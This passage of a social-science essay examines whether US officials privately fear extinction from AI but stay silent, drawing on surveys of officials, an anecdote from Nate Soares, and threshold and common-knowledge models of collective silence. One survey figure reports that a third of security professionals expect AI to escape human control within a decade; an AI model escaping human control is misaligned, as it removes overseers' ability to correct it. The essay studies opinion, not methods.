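4. Everyone also estimates about ten neutral facts, with true values spread from around 5% to 95%.
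5. The researchers pay a bonus for accurate guesses. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommends a related method called reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's judgments. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to be useful, but the researchers can check a guess about other respondents as soon as the survey closes.
6. Respondents may say that they have no idea. In Verasight's *Americans guess about half the country shares their core beliefs*, a poll about what it means for a statement to be true, 17% were unsure how many people shared their view and 11% did not understand the question. If the researchers insisted on a number, many such people might write 50%.
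7. Each person says whether she would disapprove of someone who brought up extinction from AI in conversation, and how many others she thinks would.

An ordinary poll's sample size would be enough for the survey. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 25 points, 1,000 guesses would estimate the average to within about 1.5 points. Average guesses of around 62% for concern and 41% for high risk would fit the statistical explanation, provided that the neutral questions showed an equally strong pull. Average guesses of 45% and 20% would be strong evidence that respondents misread the norm. If they underestimated liking for AI tools by just as much, they would be misreading how much other people care about AI in general.

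The researchers should report separately what share of concerned respondents think that fewer than half of Americans are concerned. If the share is one in ten, most concerned Americans already know they are in the majority, and few would learn anything from a campaign telling them so. If it is six in ten, most concerned Americans wrongly believe they are in the minority. A version of the survey for legislators would have to ask about colleagues as well as voters, because a legislator can be right about one group and wrong about the other.

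## What officials say in private and in public, and what they think others believe

Officials who fear extinction from AI may be hiding this fear from voters and colleagues, and they may misjudge what either group thinks. There is little direct evidence about officials' private views on extinction, and much of it comes from one campaigner. Researchers have measured what officials think the public believes far more carefully, but on issues other than AI.

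### What surveys of officials have asked

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. The nonprofit CivicPulse surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%.

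These officials mostly feared ordinary harms. Across both years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. The outcome closest to extinction was war between great powers, which 56% expected AI to make more likely. Most thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so whatever they believed, they had little occasion to speak about it.

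State legislators were also concerned about AI before ChatGPT, at least in general terms. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 of them for *How New Issues Become Polarized* and heard from 129 offices, or about 2%. Legislators had to choose whether AI's social and ethical risks would not be too hard to deal with or were a major concern. Overall, 73% chose major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. Legislators who cared about AI were probably more likely to reply, and many of them would have taken "social and ethical risks" to mean bias and privacy.

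Newer surveys in Washington have covered more people but asked about other things. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 27% of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informs their perspective on a topic. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI. According to Punchbowl News' *Lawmakers want Congress to lead on AI regulation*, a survey of senior congressional staff found that most lawmakers want Congress to take charge. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that in a YouGov survey of British members of parliament that year, 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. None of these results shows how many officials fear extinction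 from AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people now serving in government. Its report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), found that 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 10 million people. A third expected AI to escape human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. For 61%, the chance of a catastrophe was already at or above the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

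Only 40% put that chance at 5% or more, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have put it lower and still found it too high or only just acceptable. Officials can therefore want to slow down without thinking a disaster is likely. The catastrophe in this survey was much less extreme than the outcome AI Impacts asked researchers about, which was extinction or permanent disempowerment. Ten million people are about one in 800 of the world's population, and the catastrophe could come from terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. Yet half of the researchers gave the more extreme outcome at least a 5% chance. The security professionals were asked about an earlier deadline, but they don't seem to have been more alarmed than the researchers.

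The think tank also suggests that its respondents say less in public than in private. It writes that the strong consensus for mandatory regulation in the anonymous answers "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". In its clearest figure for this consensus, 93% of 42 cybersecurity experts wanted mandatory rules on the cybersecurity risks of AI. But support for such rules may not reflect a private fear of extinction, and serving officials may not be free to campaign for any law.

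The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Some of the publicity overstated the results. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the lead author calls respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, although two thirds of them did not predict this.

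### What members of Congress say in public

Researchers can study officials' public statements without persuading anyone to answer a survey. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis from 2026, did this for every member of Congress at a cost of about $300:

1. A Claude model with web search collected each member's public statements on AI.
2. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how worried he or she was about a threat to all of humanity, and how far competition with China drove the member's views.
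3. The author plotted these scores against a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members of Congress. The author judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and the published list names 21, or about one in 25. The list is evenly split by party, with ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders.

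Party mattered more for what these members feared. According to the author's notes, Sanders and nine of the ten Democrats showed at least some concern about safety, though the evidence for one of them was very limited. At most four of the ten Republicans did. The other six Republicans and the remaining Democrat mainly worried that the United States would lose a race to China. A member can believe that AI will soon be very powerful and conclude that America must build it first, so counting everyone who takes AGI seriously would overstate how many fear extinction.

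The author calls the scores noisy, checked only some of them by hand, and found at least one minor error in Claude's research. A member whose remarks appeared only in a local newspaper or on social media could easily have ended up among the 151. A reader who works in policy commented that the analysis covers only what members say, and that some who speak well about a problem vote against every bill that addresses it. The analysis can't reveal fears that members hide, and it may count some members as worried when they are not.

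The public record can still affect what members of Congress think their colleagues believe. Members who relied on these statements would conclude that about 4% of their colleagues take AGI seriously. That estimate would be far too low if half of Congress were privately worried, but about right if very few were.

Some members have raised the danger openly. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes an American politician who in the summer of 2025 called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". The Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's discussion in April 2026, where most members talked about issues such as federal data, pornographic deepfakes and energy use. But Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who is not among the 21, asked whether "we might be simultaneously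 engineering our own destruction". A question like this lets a politician bring up extinction without giving his own view. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that by September, after warnings from Anthropic staff, dozens of members were calling for urgent action on AI.

### A dinner and a book

The best-known evidence that officials are more worried about AI in private than in public comes from Nate Soares. His June 2025 essay for MIRI describes a dinner with an elected official where Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official said he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, and he thought this could begin in as little as three years.

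Soares tells what seems to be the same story on the website of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version he writes of "dinners" and of guests who mentioned terrorists, but the official's reply is nearly identical. Both versions probably describe the same worried official.

Soares also writes that several members of Congress had praised the book to him in private, but none was yet willing to endorse it publicly. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment.

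This is weak evidence about officials in general. Soares does not name the official or the members of Congress, and says he may not share all the details, so readers cannot check his account. Officials who agree to dine with someone from MIRI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Soares also stands to benefit from the story, because he asks readers of the essay to preorder his book. People have suggested to him that the politicians were only saying what their supporters wanted to hear.

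Politeness could account for most of the praise, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 members of Congress fear extinction, and that 9 of those 10 would praise the book to its author. Suppose also that half of the other 90 would praise it out of courtesy. Then 54 members would praise the book, and only 9 of them, or one in six, would be afraid.

The official's reply at dinner is better evidence of what this one official believes than private praise is of what members of Congress believe, because it is harder to dismiss as politeness. If he had only wanted to please the guests, he could have agreed with them about Iran, but he told them they were worrying about too small a problem. He may have known what Soares believed and wanted to please him in particular, but few people would volunteer such a remark unless they were worried themselves.

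The official spoke frankly at the dinner, while the guests kept quiet about what Soares takes to be their real fears. They told Soares afterwards that the official's reply had surprised them. The dinner therefore shows people who advise officials misjudging an official. It doesn't show that the official misjudged his colleagues, and Soares does not report asking him about them.

One commenter on the essay argued instead that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, and that people were now more willing to admit their sympathy. If so, private praise in 2025 may have come from officials who had only recently become worried and had not yet decided what to say. Soares agreed that better AI explained part of the change, but replied that congressional staff had already received him well in summer 2023 and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before some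 of the advances that drew Washington's attention.

### Alone, or afraid of the cost?

A worried official may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone or because she fears the consequences of speaking. Learning how many colleagues share her worry would help only if she thinks she is alone. Her fear of the consequences may be justified, if her party's leaders would take away her committee seat, or mistaken, if she expects ridicule from colleagues who would be relieved.

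In the discussion below his MIRI essay, Soares says he suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at contradicting a consensus for evidence that doing so would go badly. He is talking mainly about people who advise officials, but the same could be true of officials.

The response to his book suggests that the real risks of speaking out matter as well. Soares recalls that of the seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly and one gave it qualified support. The American officials whose praise appears on the book's website had all left the posts listed beside their names. People who no longer face voters or a chain of command have less to lose by speaking, which could explain why they praised the book publicly when members of Congress would not. They may also have been more worried, or had more time to read. Publicly praising a book called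 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commits a politician to a stronger position than saying she is concerned. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, recommended its proposals while explaining that he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction.

Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation because it did not name the real danger. Neither can show what would have happened to a blunter bill. Soares recalls, though he is unsure of his memory, that he expected at the time that such a bill would be less likely to pass. He wanted it anyway because he thought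 it would improve the public debate.

Legislators have changed their stated reasons for supporting an AI bill to win votes, as hearing records from Idaho show. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 bill on algorithms that help courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. Its supporters first warned of racial bias. When opponents denied that the algorithms were biased, the Republican sponsor argued that the public needed to see how they worked. The legislature removed the requirement to prove the tools free of bias and passed the bill unanimously. The bill did not concern human extinction, but a colleague who heard only the later speeches could have misjudged why its supporters cared.

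Some officials are less worried in private than the mood around them suggests. During the alarm of September 2026, the senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, was wrong. The lawmaker added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. A colleague who expected this lawmaker to disapprove of Coxon's warning would have been right. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that several Republican senators openly dismissed the warnings as a way for AI companies to gain from regulation.

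The risk to officials of speaking publicly also varies between countries and over time. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 125 British lawmakers back ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. Public support on this scale suggests that joining the campaign has not been very risky for them.

### How officials misread the public

On other issues, researchers have often asked officials to estimate public opinion and compared their guesses with polls. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the American public. The professionals, who worked in government, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups, estimated what share of Americans held certain views, such as that trade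 is good for the economy.

The professionals' average guess was clearly wrong on 23 of 24 questions. They overestimated how inward-looking Americans were. In 2018 and 2020, at least 94% of the professionals underestimated how many Americans thought trade was good for the economy. In 2020, 91% overestimated how many wanted to reduce the country's commitment to NATO. Across the questions, a policy's popularity had almost no correlation (0.06) with how popular the professionals thought it was, while the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.82 in comparable studies of domestic issues.

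Kertzer and colleagues explain such guesses with a model from social psychology. A person who has to estimate what a group thinks can project her own view onto it or rely on a stereotype of it, and the more similar she thinks the group is to herself, the more she projects. Leaving out random error, her guess is

*Y* = *D* × *E* + (1 − *D*) × *S*

where *E* is her own view, *S* is her stereotype of the group, and *D* is how similar she thinks the group is to her, from 0 to 1. If *D* is 1, she attributes her own view to everyone. If *D* is 0, she repeats the stereotype.

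Professionals who supported outward-looking policies and those who opposed them both underestimated the policies' popularity. Supporters guessed somewhat higher, so they did project their own views onto the public. But the stereotype of an isolationist public outweighed this, since supporters would have overestimated the policies' popularity if they had mainly projected.

Foreign policy professionals exaggerated how far the public disagreed with them, which Kertzer and colleagues call pluralistic ignorance. But the term usually refers to people who misjudge their own group, and professionals who misjudge voters could still know what their colleagues think.

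Guessing towards the middle could also explain part of the result, although Kertzer and colleagues found that the errors were not accounted for by professionals imagining an evenly divided public. They have stronger evidence for a stereotype from a 2018 experiment, in which 588 professionals and 1,000 members of the public considered whether the United States should send troops to drive back an invading army. Half of each group read that NATO supported this, and the other half read that NATO opposed it.

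NATO's support made the public and the professionals more favourable by similar amounts, but the professionals underestimated its effect on the public. The professionals who most strongly stereotyped the public as isolationist made the largest errors, and members of the public estimated public opinion more accurately than the professionals did. Caution about percentages would not easily explain either finding by itself.

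In domestic politics, politicians and other political elites usually project their own views onto the public instead, according to several studies reviewed by Kertzer and colleagues. But politicians sometimes rely on stereotypes in domestic politics too. Studies by Broockman and Skovron and by Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found that American politicians and congressional staff, especially Republicans, tended to think public opinion was more conservative than it was. Projection can't explain why liberal politicians would make this mistake. Both research teams mostly attribute the errors to whom officials hear from, such as corporate lobbyists and unusually active constituents.

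### Which pattern would AI follow?

The formula predicts that an official would make different mistakes about voters than about colleagues. Suppose her stereotype of every group is that 20% of its members fear extinction. Her own view counts as 100 if she fears extinction and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose also that she sees her party colleagues as quite similar to herself, members of the other party as less similar, and voters as very different. The figures in the table are illustrative.

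| Group she is judging | Similarity (*D*) | Her guess if she is worried | Her guess if she is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 0.1 | 28% | 18% |
| Members of the other party | 0.2 | 36% | 16% |
| Members of her own party | 0.5 | 60% | 10% |

If half of each group is actually worried, the worried official greatly underestimates how many voters are worried but slightly overestimates how many in her own party are. She would have no reason to feel alone among the colleagues she probably cares about most. Advocates would not welcome this prediction, which follows from people's tendency to project their own views more onto those who are similar to them.

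Advocates can answer that worried colleagues hide their fear, and that members see each other's silence every day. In the model, this would lower an official's stereotype of her colleagues and perhaps make her project less. At *D* = 0.2 and *S* = 5%, her guess for her own party would fall to 24%. So the advocates' claim holds only if officials rely more on what their colleagues say than on their own feelings, as the bystanders in Miller's account did.

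Officials could underestimate or overestimate the public's fear of AI. They might underestimate it if they accept the stereotype that voters care about jobs and electricity bills and regard extinction as science fiction. Another stereotype, that voters have been frightened by films about killer robots, would lead officials to overestimate it. Lobbying could also skew their estimates, since an official who mostly hears from AI companies may think voters are keen on the technology, while one who receives many letters from campaigners may think they are terrified.

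Foreign policy is perhaps a better guide than domestic policy to how officials would judge voters' views on AI, because both subjects are technical and officials may assume that ordinary people think about them very differently than they do. But AI has become a campaign issue, and Democratic and Republican voters have moved apart on it. That makes it more like the domestic issues on which politicians tend to project their own views onto voters. Existing studies don't show which resemblance matters more.

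Researchers could use this model to work out both how much officials project (*D*) and how strong their stereotype is (*S*) by asking worried and unworried officials what percentage of their colleagues are afraid. The two groups' average guesses differ by *D* × 100 points, and the unworried officials' average equals (1 − *D*) × *S*. If worried officials guess 45% on average and unworried officials guess 15%, then *D* is 0.3 and *S* is 15/0.7, or about 21%. This calculation assumes that both groups share the same stereotype and think themselves equally similar to their colleagues.

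### Asking officials about each other

No published survey seems to have asked officials how many of their colleagues fear extinction from AI. The closest existing question comes from a survey of senior congressional staff by Punchbowl News' *The Canvass*, in which 13% thought Congress was likely to pass AI regulation that year, compared with 82% for a law on aviation. Staff could have expected no AI law even if they thought every member was worried, because Congress often fails to act on shared concerns.

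In their NATO experiment, Kertzer and colleagues asked the professionals to estimate support among "foreign policy decision-makers and experts" as well as among the public. This let them compare the professionals' guesses about their own group with its actual views. Asking officials the same two questions about AI would help show whether they misjudge voters or colleagues.

The evidence on AI itself is only anecdotal. The friend of Soares who had worked on SB 1047 advised him on which endorsements of his book would impress people in Washington. As the endorsements came in, the friend said they were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of what people could acceptably say in public. Advocates predict this kind of surprise, and here it came from someone who knows the politics of AI well. But most of the endorsements came from people who did not hold elected office, and the friend still doubted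 that SB 1047 should have been blunter.

Soares also told MIRI's readers that many people in Washington wrongly believe most scientists dismiss the danger and only a few radicals take it seriously. If he is right, officials misjudge experts as well as each other. The AI Impacts survey partly supports him on what researchers believe, but no survey has shown what officials think researchers believe.

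The Institute for Security and Technology could have learned much more from its survey by also asking respondents what share of the others put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more. The true share was 40%. Respondents who guessed towards the middle would overestimate it slightly, guessing about 45% if they halved the log-odds. An average guess of 20% would suggest that national security professionals underestimate one another's concern. The guesses of those who themselves put the chance at 5% or more would show whether they thought few others shared their view.

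Getting members of Congress to answer such a question would be much harder. Only about 2% of state legislators replied to Jacobson and colleagues, and those who reply to a survey on AI may be unusually worried. Researchers could reduce this bias by adding the question to a general survey whose invitation does not mention AI. They would also have to convince members that nobody could trace their answers, since a member who fears a leak may give researchers the same cautious answer she gives colleagues.

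## How a worried majority can stay silent, and how silence ends

A member of Congress who won't admit in an anonymous survey that she fears extinction from AI is unlikely to admit it to her colleagues. They notice that she never raises the subject, and some conclude that she isn't worried. If most members reason like this, a worried majority can stay silent for years even though no one has told them to.

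### How silence feeds itself

The misunderstanding can build up as follows:

1. A worried member wants to know whether her colleagues share her fear. She can't observe their private beliefs, so she goes by what they say.
2. Hardly anyone mentions extinction, and she infers that hardly anyone fears it.
3. She expects to look odd if she brings it up, so she asks about jobs and deepfakes.
4. Her colleagues hear one more member discuss AI without mentioning extinction. Those who are worried feel a little more alone, and they ask about jobs and deepfakes too.

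The fourth step leads back to the second, with more silence to mislead everyone. Like the confused student in Miller's account, each worried member misreads other people's silence. She assumes that they aren't worried, although she knows that she is silent out of caution.

Silence can take hold even if nobody starts with a false belief. In Lütz and Wardil's model, every meeting begins in silence because nobody has spoken yet, and those present take the silence for the norm. They then take turns either copying what others are doing or acting on their own inclination, and afterwards each person may adopt the view she has just displayed. Half of the population was inclined to speak at first. When copying was rare and a single speaker could easily sway others, many people broke the silence by the end of a meeting. When copying was very common, hardly anyone spoke, and eventually nobody wanted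 to. Pluralistic ignorance had then disappeared because people had come to hold the view they had been displaying.

Something similar may have happened to the Princeton men whose attitudes to drinking drifted towards the supposed norm. If officials' unspoken worry fades in the same way, campaigners have limited time to reveal it. But the model leaves out news from outside the group, and officials keep reading about AI, which could renew their worry.

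*Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (Aghbolagh, Ye and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the general pattern of the Princeton results with a different model, in which people want both to match the behaviour around them and to act on their own opinions. Since different models can produce pluralistic ignorance, we can't tell how it arose in a group just from finding it there.

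### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out how many people end up acting when each waits for others to go first. His main example is a potential riot. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd she would have to see rioting before she joined in. Imagine 100 people in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99:

1. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone.
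2. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter, so he joins.
3. The person with threshold 2 has seen two rioters and joins as well. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

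The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd with thresholds of *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share rioting at time *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

The average threshold is a poor predictor of how many people will act. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted, but just above that value, nearly everyone did. A survey could therefore find that the average official is fairly willing to talk about extinction, and we still couldn't predict from that average whether a few officials would do so or nearly all.

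It also matters who has already acted. Suppose a woman with a threshold of 50% sees 48 of 100 people rioting. If everyone counted equally, she would hold back. But 20 of the 100 are her friends, 15 of them have joined, and she counts each friend twice. For her, this is equivalent to 63 rioters among 120 people, or 52.5%, so she joins. A lawmaker may likewise give more weight to members of her own party.

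A chain of this kind can also break because people act in secret. Granovetter's example is family planning. Women who have adopted it may hide this from their neighbours, some of whom would adopt it too if they knew how many others had. He calls this pluralistic ignorance.

### One hundred lawmakers

A lawmaker's decision to speak may depend less on how many colleagues have spoken than on how many she thinks share her worry. Suppose that 60 of 100 lawmakers fear extinction from AI, and that each of them speaks only if she believes enough lawmakers are worried. For one, enough is 1%, for another it is 2%, and so on up to 60%. If everyone believes that 20% are worried, 20 of the worried lawmakers speak and the other 40 stay silent.

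The mistaken belief looks accurate because 20 of the 100 are speaking. Any shared belief between 0% and 60% would seem to be confirmed in the same way. If a survey reveals the true figure of 60%, that figure meets every threshold, and all 60 speak.

This silence would end if lawmakers made even a rough allowance for their colleagues' caution. Suppose they assume that for every two colleagues who speak, one more is worried but silent. When they see 20 speakers, they infer that 30% are worried, so 30 speak. They then infer 45%, so 45 speak. The next inference is 67%, which is enough for all 60 worried lawmakers to speak.

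The 20 thresholds between 1% and 20% could stay the same while the other 40 are above 60%, because those lawmakers have other reasons to stay silent. Party leaders might punish anyone who embarrasses them, for example. If everyone again believes that 20% are worried, 20 lawmakers speak, and the number is still 20 after they learn that the true figure is 60%.

Making it safer to speak might help in this second parliament, but perhaps only if lawmakers also learn the survey result. Suppose the 40 high thresholds run from 61% to 100%, and party leaders become more tolerant, which lowers each threshold by 20 points. Nobody new speaks while everyone believes that 20% are worried. If lawmakers also learn the true figure, the 20 whose thresholds are now between 41% and 60% speak as well.

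| Thresholds of the 60 worried lawmakers | Speakers if all believe 20% are worried | Speakers if all know that 60% are |
|---|---|---|
| One at each point from 1% to 60% | 20 | 60 |
| 20 from 1% to 20%, 40 from 61% to 100% | 20 | 20 |
| The same, after each falls by 20 points | 20 | 40 |

An ordinary survey could not distinguish the first parliament from the second. In both, 60% of lawmakers are privately worried, but on average they guess that only 20% are. Both parliaments are in pluralistic ignorance, but it keeps lawmakers silent only in the first. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask lawmakers what else stops them from speaking, or reveal the true figure and see who speaks.

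### Where thresholds come from

Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, derives them from two motives. People gain socially from taking the same public position as many others, and they suffer when they misrepresent what they think. Kuran's subject is revolution, but his reasoning can also apply to AI.

Let *x* be a lawmaker's private view, from 0 if she would like to dismiss warnings of extinction to 1 if she would like to give one herself. Let *S* be the share of colleagues she expects to give such warnings. In a simple version of the model, both motives count equally and grow in proportion. Warning is then worth *S* + *x* to her, and dismissing the danger is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). She gives a warning if

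*S* > 1 − *x*

A very worried lawmaker, with *x* at 0.8, speaks out once she expects more than 20% of her colleagues to do so. A lawmaker with *x* at 0.4 speaks out only if she expects more than 60% to. If party leaders double the social reward for dismissing the danger, the first lawmaker's threshold rises from 20% to about 47%, even though she is just as worried.

Kuran's own examples include both kinds of parliament. In one, nobody publicly supports the opposition, but if people come to expect that more than 20% will, support spreads until it is unanimous. In another, no rise in expectations is large enough to start a revolution.

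Kuran uses the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later he had fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. Kuran argues that it came as a surprise because many Iranians had hidden their opposition from each other as well as from the government.

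This history gives advocates only partial support. Kuran attributes the start of the French and Iranian revolutions largely to governments easing repression, which made dissent less dangerous, and not just to people discovering that others agreed with them. He also chose revolutions that had surprised people, so his cases can't show how often hidden discontent leads to nothing. The citizens he describes ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny, but a lawmaker on a closely divided committee might speak up because her voice could decide a vote.

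### Why a public list differs from a private briefing

Suppose a lawmaker will speak out only if she expects 30 colleagues to join her. An adviser tells her privately that 60 are worried. She believes him, but assumes that her colleagues haven't heard this and that only the usual 20 will speak, so she stays silent. If the adviser briefs all 60 worried lawmakers separately, each may reason the same way, and the number of speakers would stay at 20 even though all 60 would know how many are worried.

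This is a coordination problem, in which each person wants to take part only if enough others do. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) gives the example of a march that millions of people would join if a million others did. The march may attract everyone or nobody, and either outcome sustains itself. Chwe argues that to get from nobody marching to everyone marching, organisers have to create common knowledge of the march.

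Nobody can think through an endless series of beliefs about what others know, but a public event makes this unnecessary. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026), participants read stories about two people who both knew of an event, such as a car crash, and judged whether it was reasonable to credit them with beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. This seemed reasonable to 63% of participants when the characters had seen the event together, and to 23% when one had seen it and the other had found out in secret. Those 23% were wrong, which suggests that some officials might leave a private briefing wrongly thinking that everyone else knows too.

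A field experiment in Mexico comes closer to comparing a private briefing with a public list, though its subject was violence against women. *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias 2019) tested an audio soap opera in a village in Oaxaca and surveyed 340 people. Some households heard it privately on CD, and others heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. The public broadcast reduced people's own acceptance of violence and their estimate of how much others accepted it. The CD had no detectable effect, even though the script said that people in the village believed beating women was wrong.

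The CD group had only 59 people, so Arias could have missed a modest effect. Hills determined which homes the loudspeaker reached. The two areas were similar on the characteristics he checked, but they may have differed in ways he did not measure. The broadcast also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline. If the result applies to AI, publicity could make officials more willing to reject the old norm but less hopeful that anything will change.

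Public pledges have also helped end customs that people found hard to abandon alone. Chwe recounts the political scientist Gerry Mackie's explanation of how foot-binding ended in China. A family that stopped binding its daughter's feet risked leaving her unable to marry. Members of anti-footbinding societies therefore pledged in public not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted over 1,000 years but ended within a generation. The pledges not only revealed opinions but also ensured that unbound daughters could marry. Lawmakers who sign a list saying they are worried about AI get no such protection unless they also promise to defend one another.

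A public list of names corrects each reader's belief about how many others are worried, and shows her that others can read it too. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, the *Statement on AI Risk*, says that voicing concern about the most severe risks can be difficult, and that the statement is meant partly to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take them seriously. The signers include Ted Lieu, a member of the House of Representatives, but the best-known are scientists and company heads. A member of Congress who reads it learns much more about what experts think than about what her colleagues think.

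Lists have two weaknesses that published survey results don't. First, a list includes only people willing to sign. In the second parliament it would have 20 names, and readers might conclude that only 20% are worried, when an anonymous survey would have shown 60%. Second, somebody has to sign first, which exposes her to the risk she wants to avoid.

Organisers can protect early signers by keeping names secret until enough people have signed. Chwe describes Callisto, a reporting system for sexual assault that lets a survivor file evidence and forwards it to the authorities only if someone else accuses the same person. A campaigner could similarly ask each lawmaker how many others must sign before she will go public, and publish a group's names only when the group is large enough for everyone in it. This could spare lawmakers from having to go first, provided they trust the campaigner not to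 leak their names. It would not win over those who refuse to sign however many others do.

### What the models can't predict

Nobody can observe thresholds before people act. Granovetter notes that they are dispositions, which are hard to measure, and that they change with the situation. A lawmaker might need 10 colleagues to speak out first in a quiet week and 50 just before an election. Asking her would help only if she could predict her own behavior.

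Granovetter describes how David Dozier tried to get round this problem, using data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's characteristics related to their thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Some of the characteristics may have been consequences of adoption. Campaigners would find it hard to do even this well for extinction risk, because few officials have spoken yet and there is little past behaviour to learn from.

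Threshold models predict much better in the laboratory. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports that a threshold model correctly predicted whether norms would change in 96% of experimental societies. But experimenters can control what participants gain or lose by breaking a norm, which nobody can do in a parliament. When participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and this kept harmful norms in place. This suggests that groups can create some of the penalties that keep their own members silent.

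Small accidents can also change the outcome. If a second person in the crowd that stopped at one rioter broke a window by mistake, the chain would restart and all 100 would riot. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do can make a group's behavior depend less on who is in it, and so make it more predictable.

Even when many officials speak at about the same time, they may not be responding to each other. Granovetter borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of people who all put up umbrellas because it has started to rain. An alarming AI incident could prompt a hundred lawmakers to speak in the same week, even if none had changed her mind about what her colleagues think. Their later accounts of their earlier views are not reliable evidence either. Kuran observes that after a revolution, people exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime.

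A cascade can also spread a view that few people hold. Suppose that only 10 of 100 lawmakers fear extinction, and all 10 say so. Another 50 are not worried but don't want to seem complacent. One of them will join once 10 colleagues have spoken, the next once 11 have, and so on up to 59. Eventually 60 lawmakers will have warned of extinction, as many as in the first parliament, but an anonymous survey would show that only 10 of them fear it, rather than all 60.

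Support of this kind can disappear as quickly as it formed. Kuran argues that new revolutionary governments persecute some of their own supporters partly because they suspect many joined without believing in the cause and would leave if they saw others leaving.

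## What happens when people are told what others think

Researchers can test whether a mistaken belief about what others think is holding people back by correcting it and watching what they do. If people then act, as the lawmakers in the first imaginary parliament did, the mistake was part of what had stopped them. The best experiments of this kind concern climate change and women's employment in Saudi Arabia, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

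### Husbands in Riyadh

Few Saudi women worked outside the home in 2017, and husbands commonly had the final word on whether their wives did. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested whether husbands were holding back because they misjudged one another:

1. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and seated them in groups of about 30 in a Riyadh hotel. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew about half of the others in the room.
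2. Each man said anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. He then guessed how many of the others agreed, and the closest guess won a gift card.
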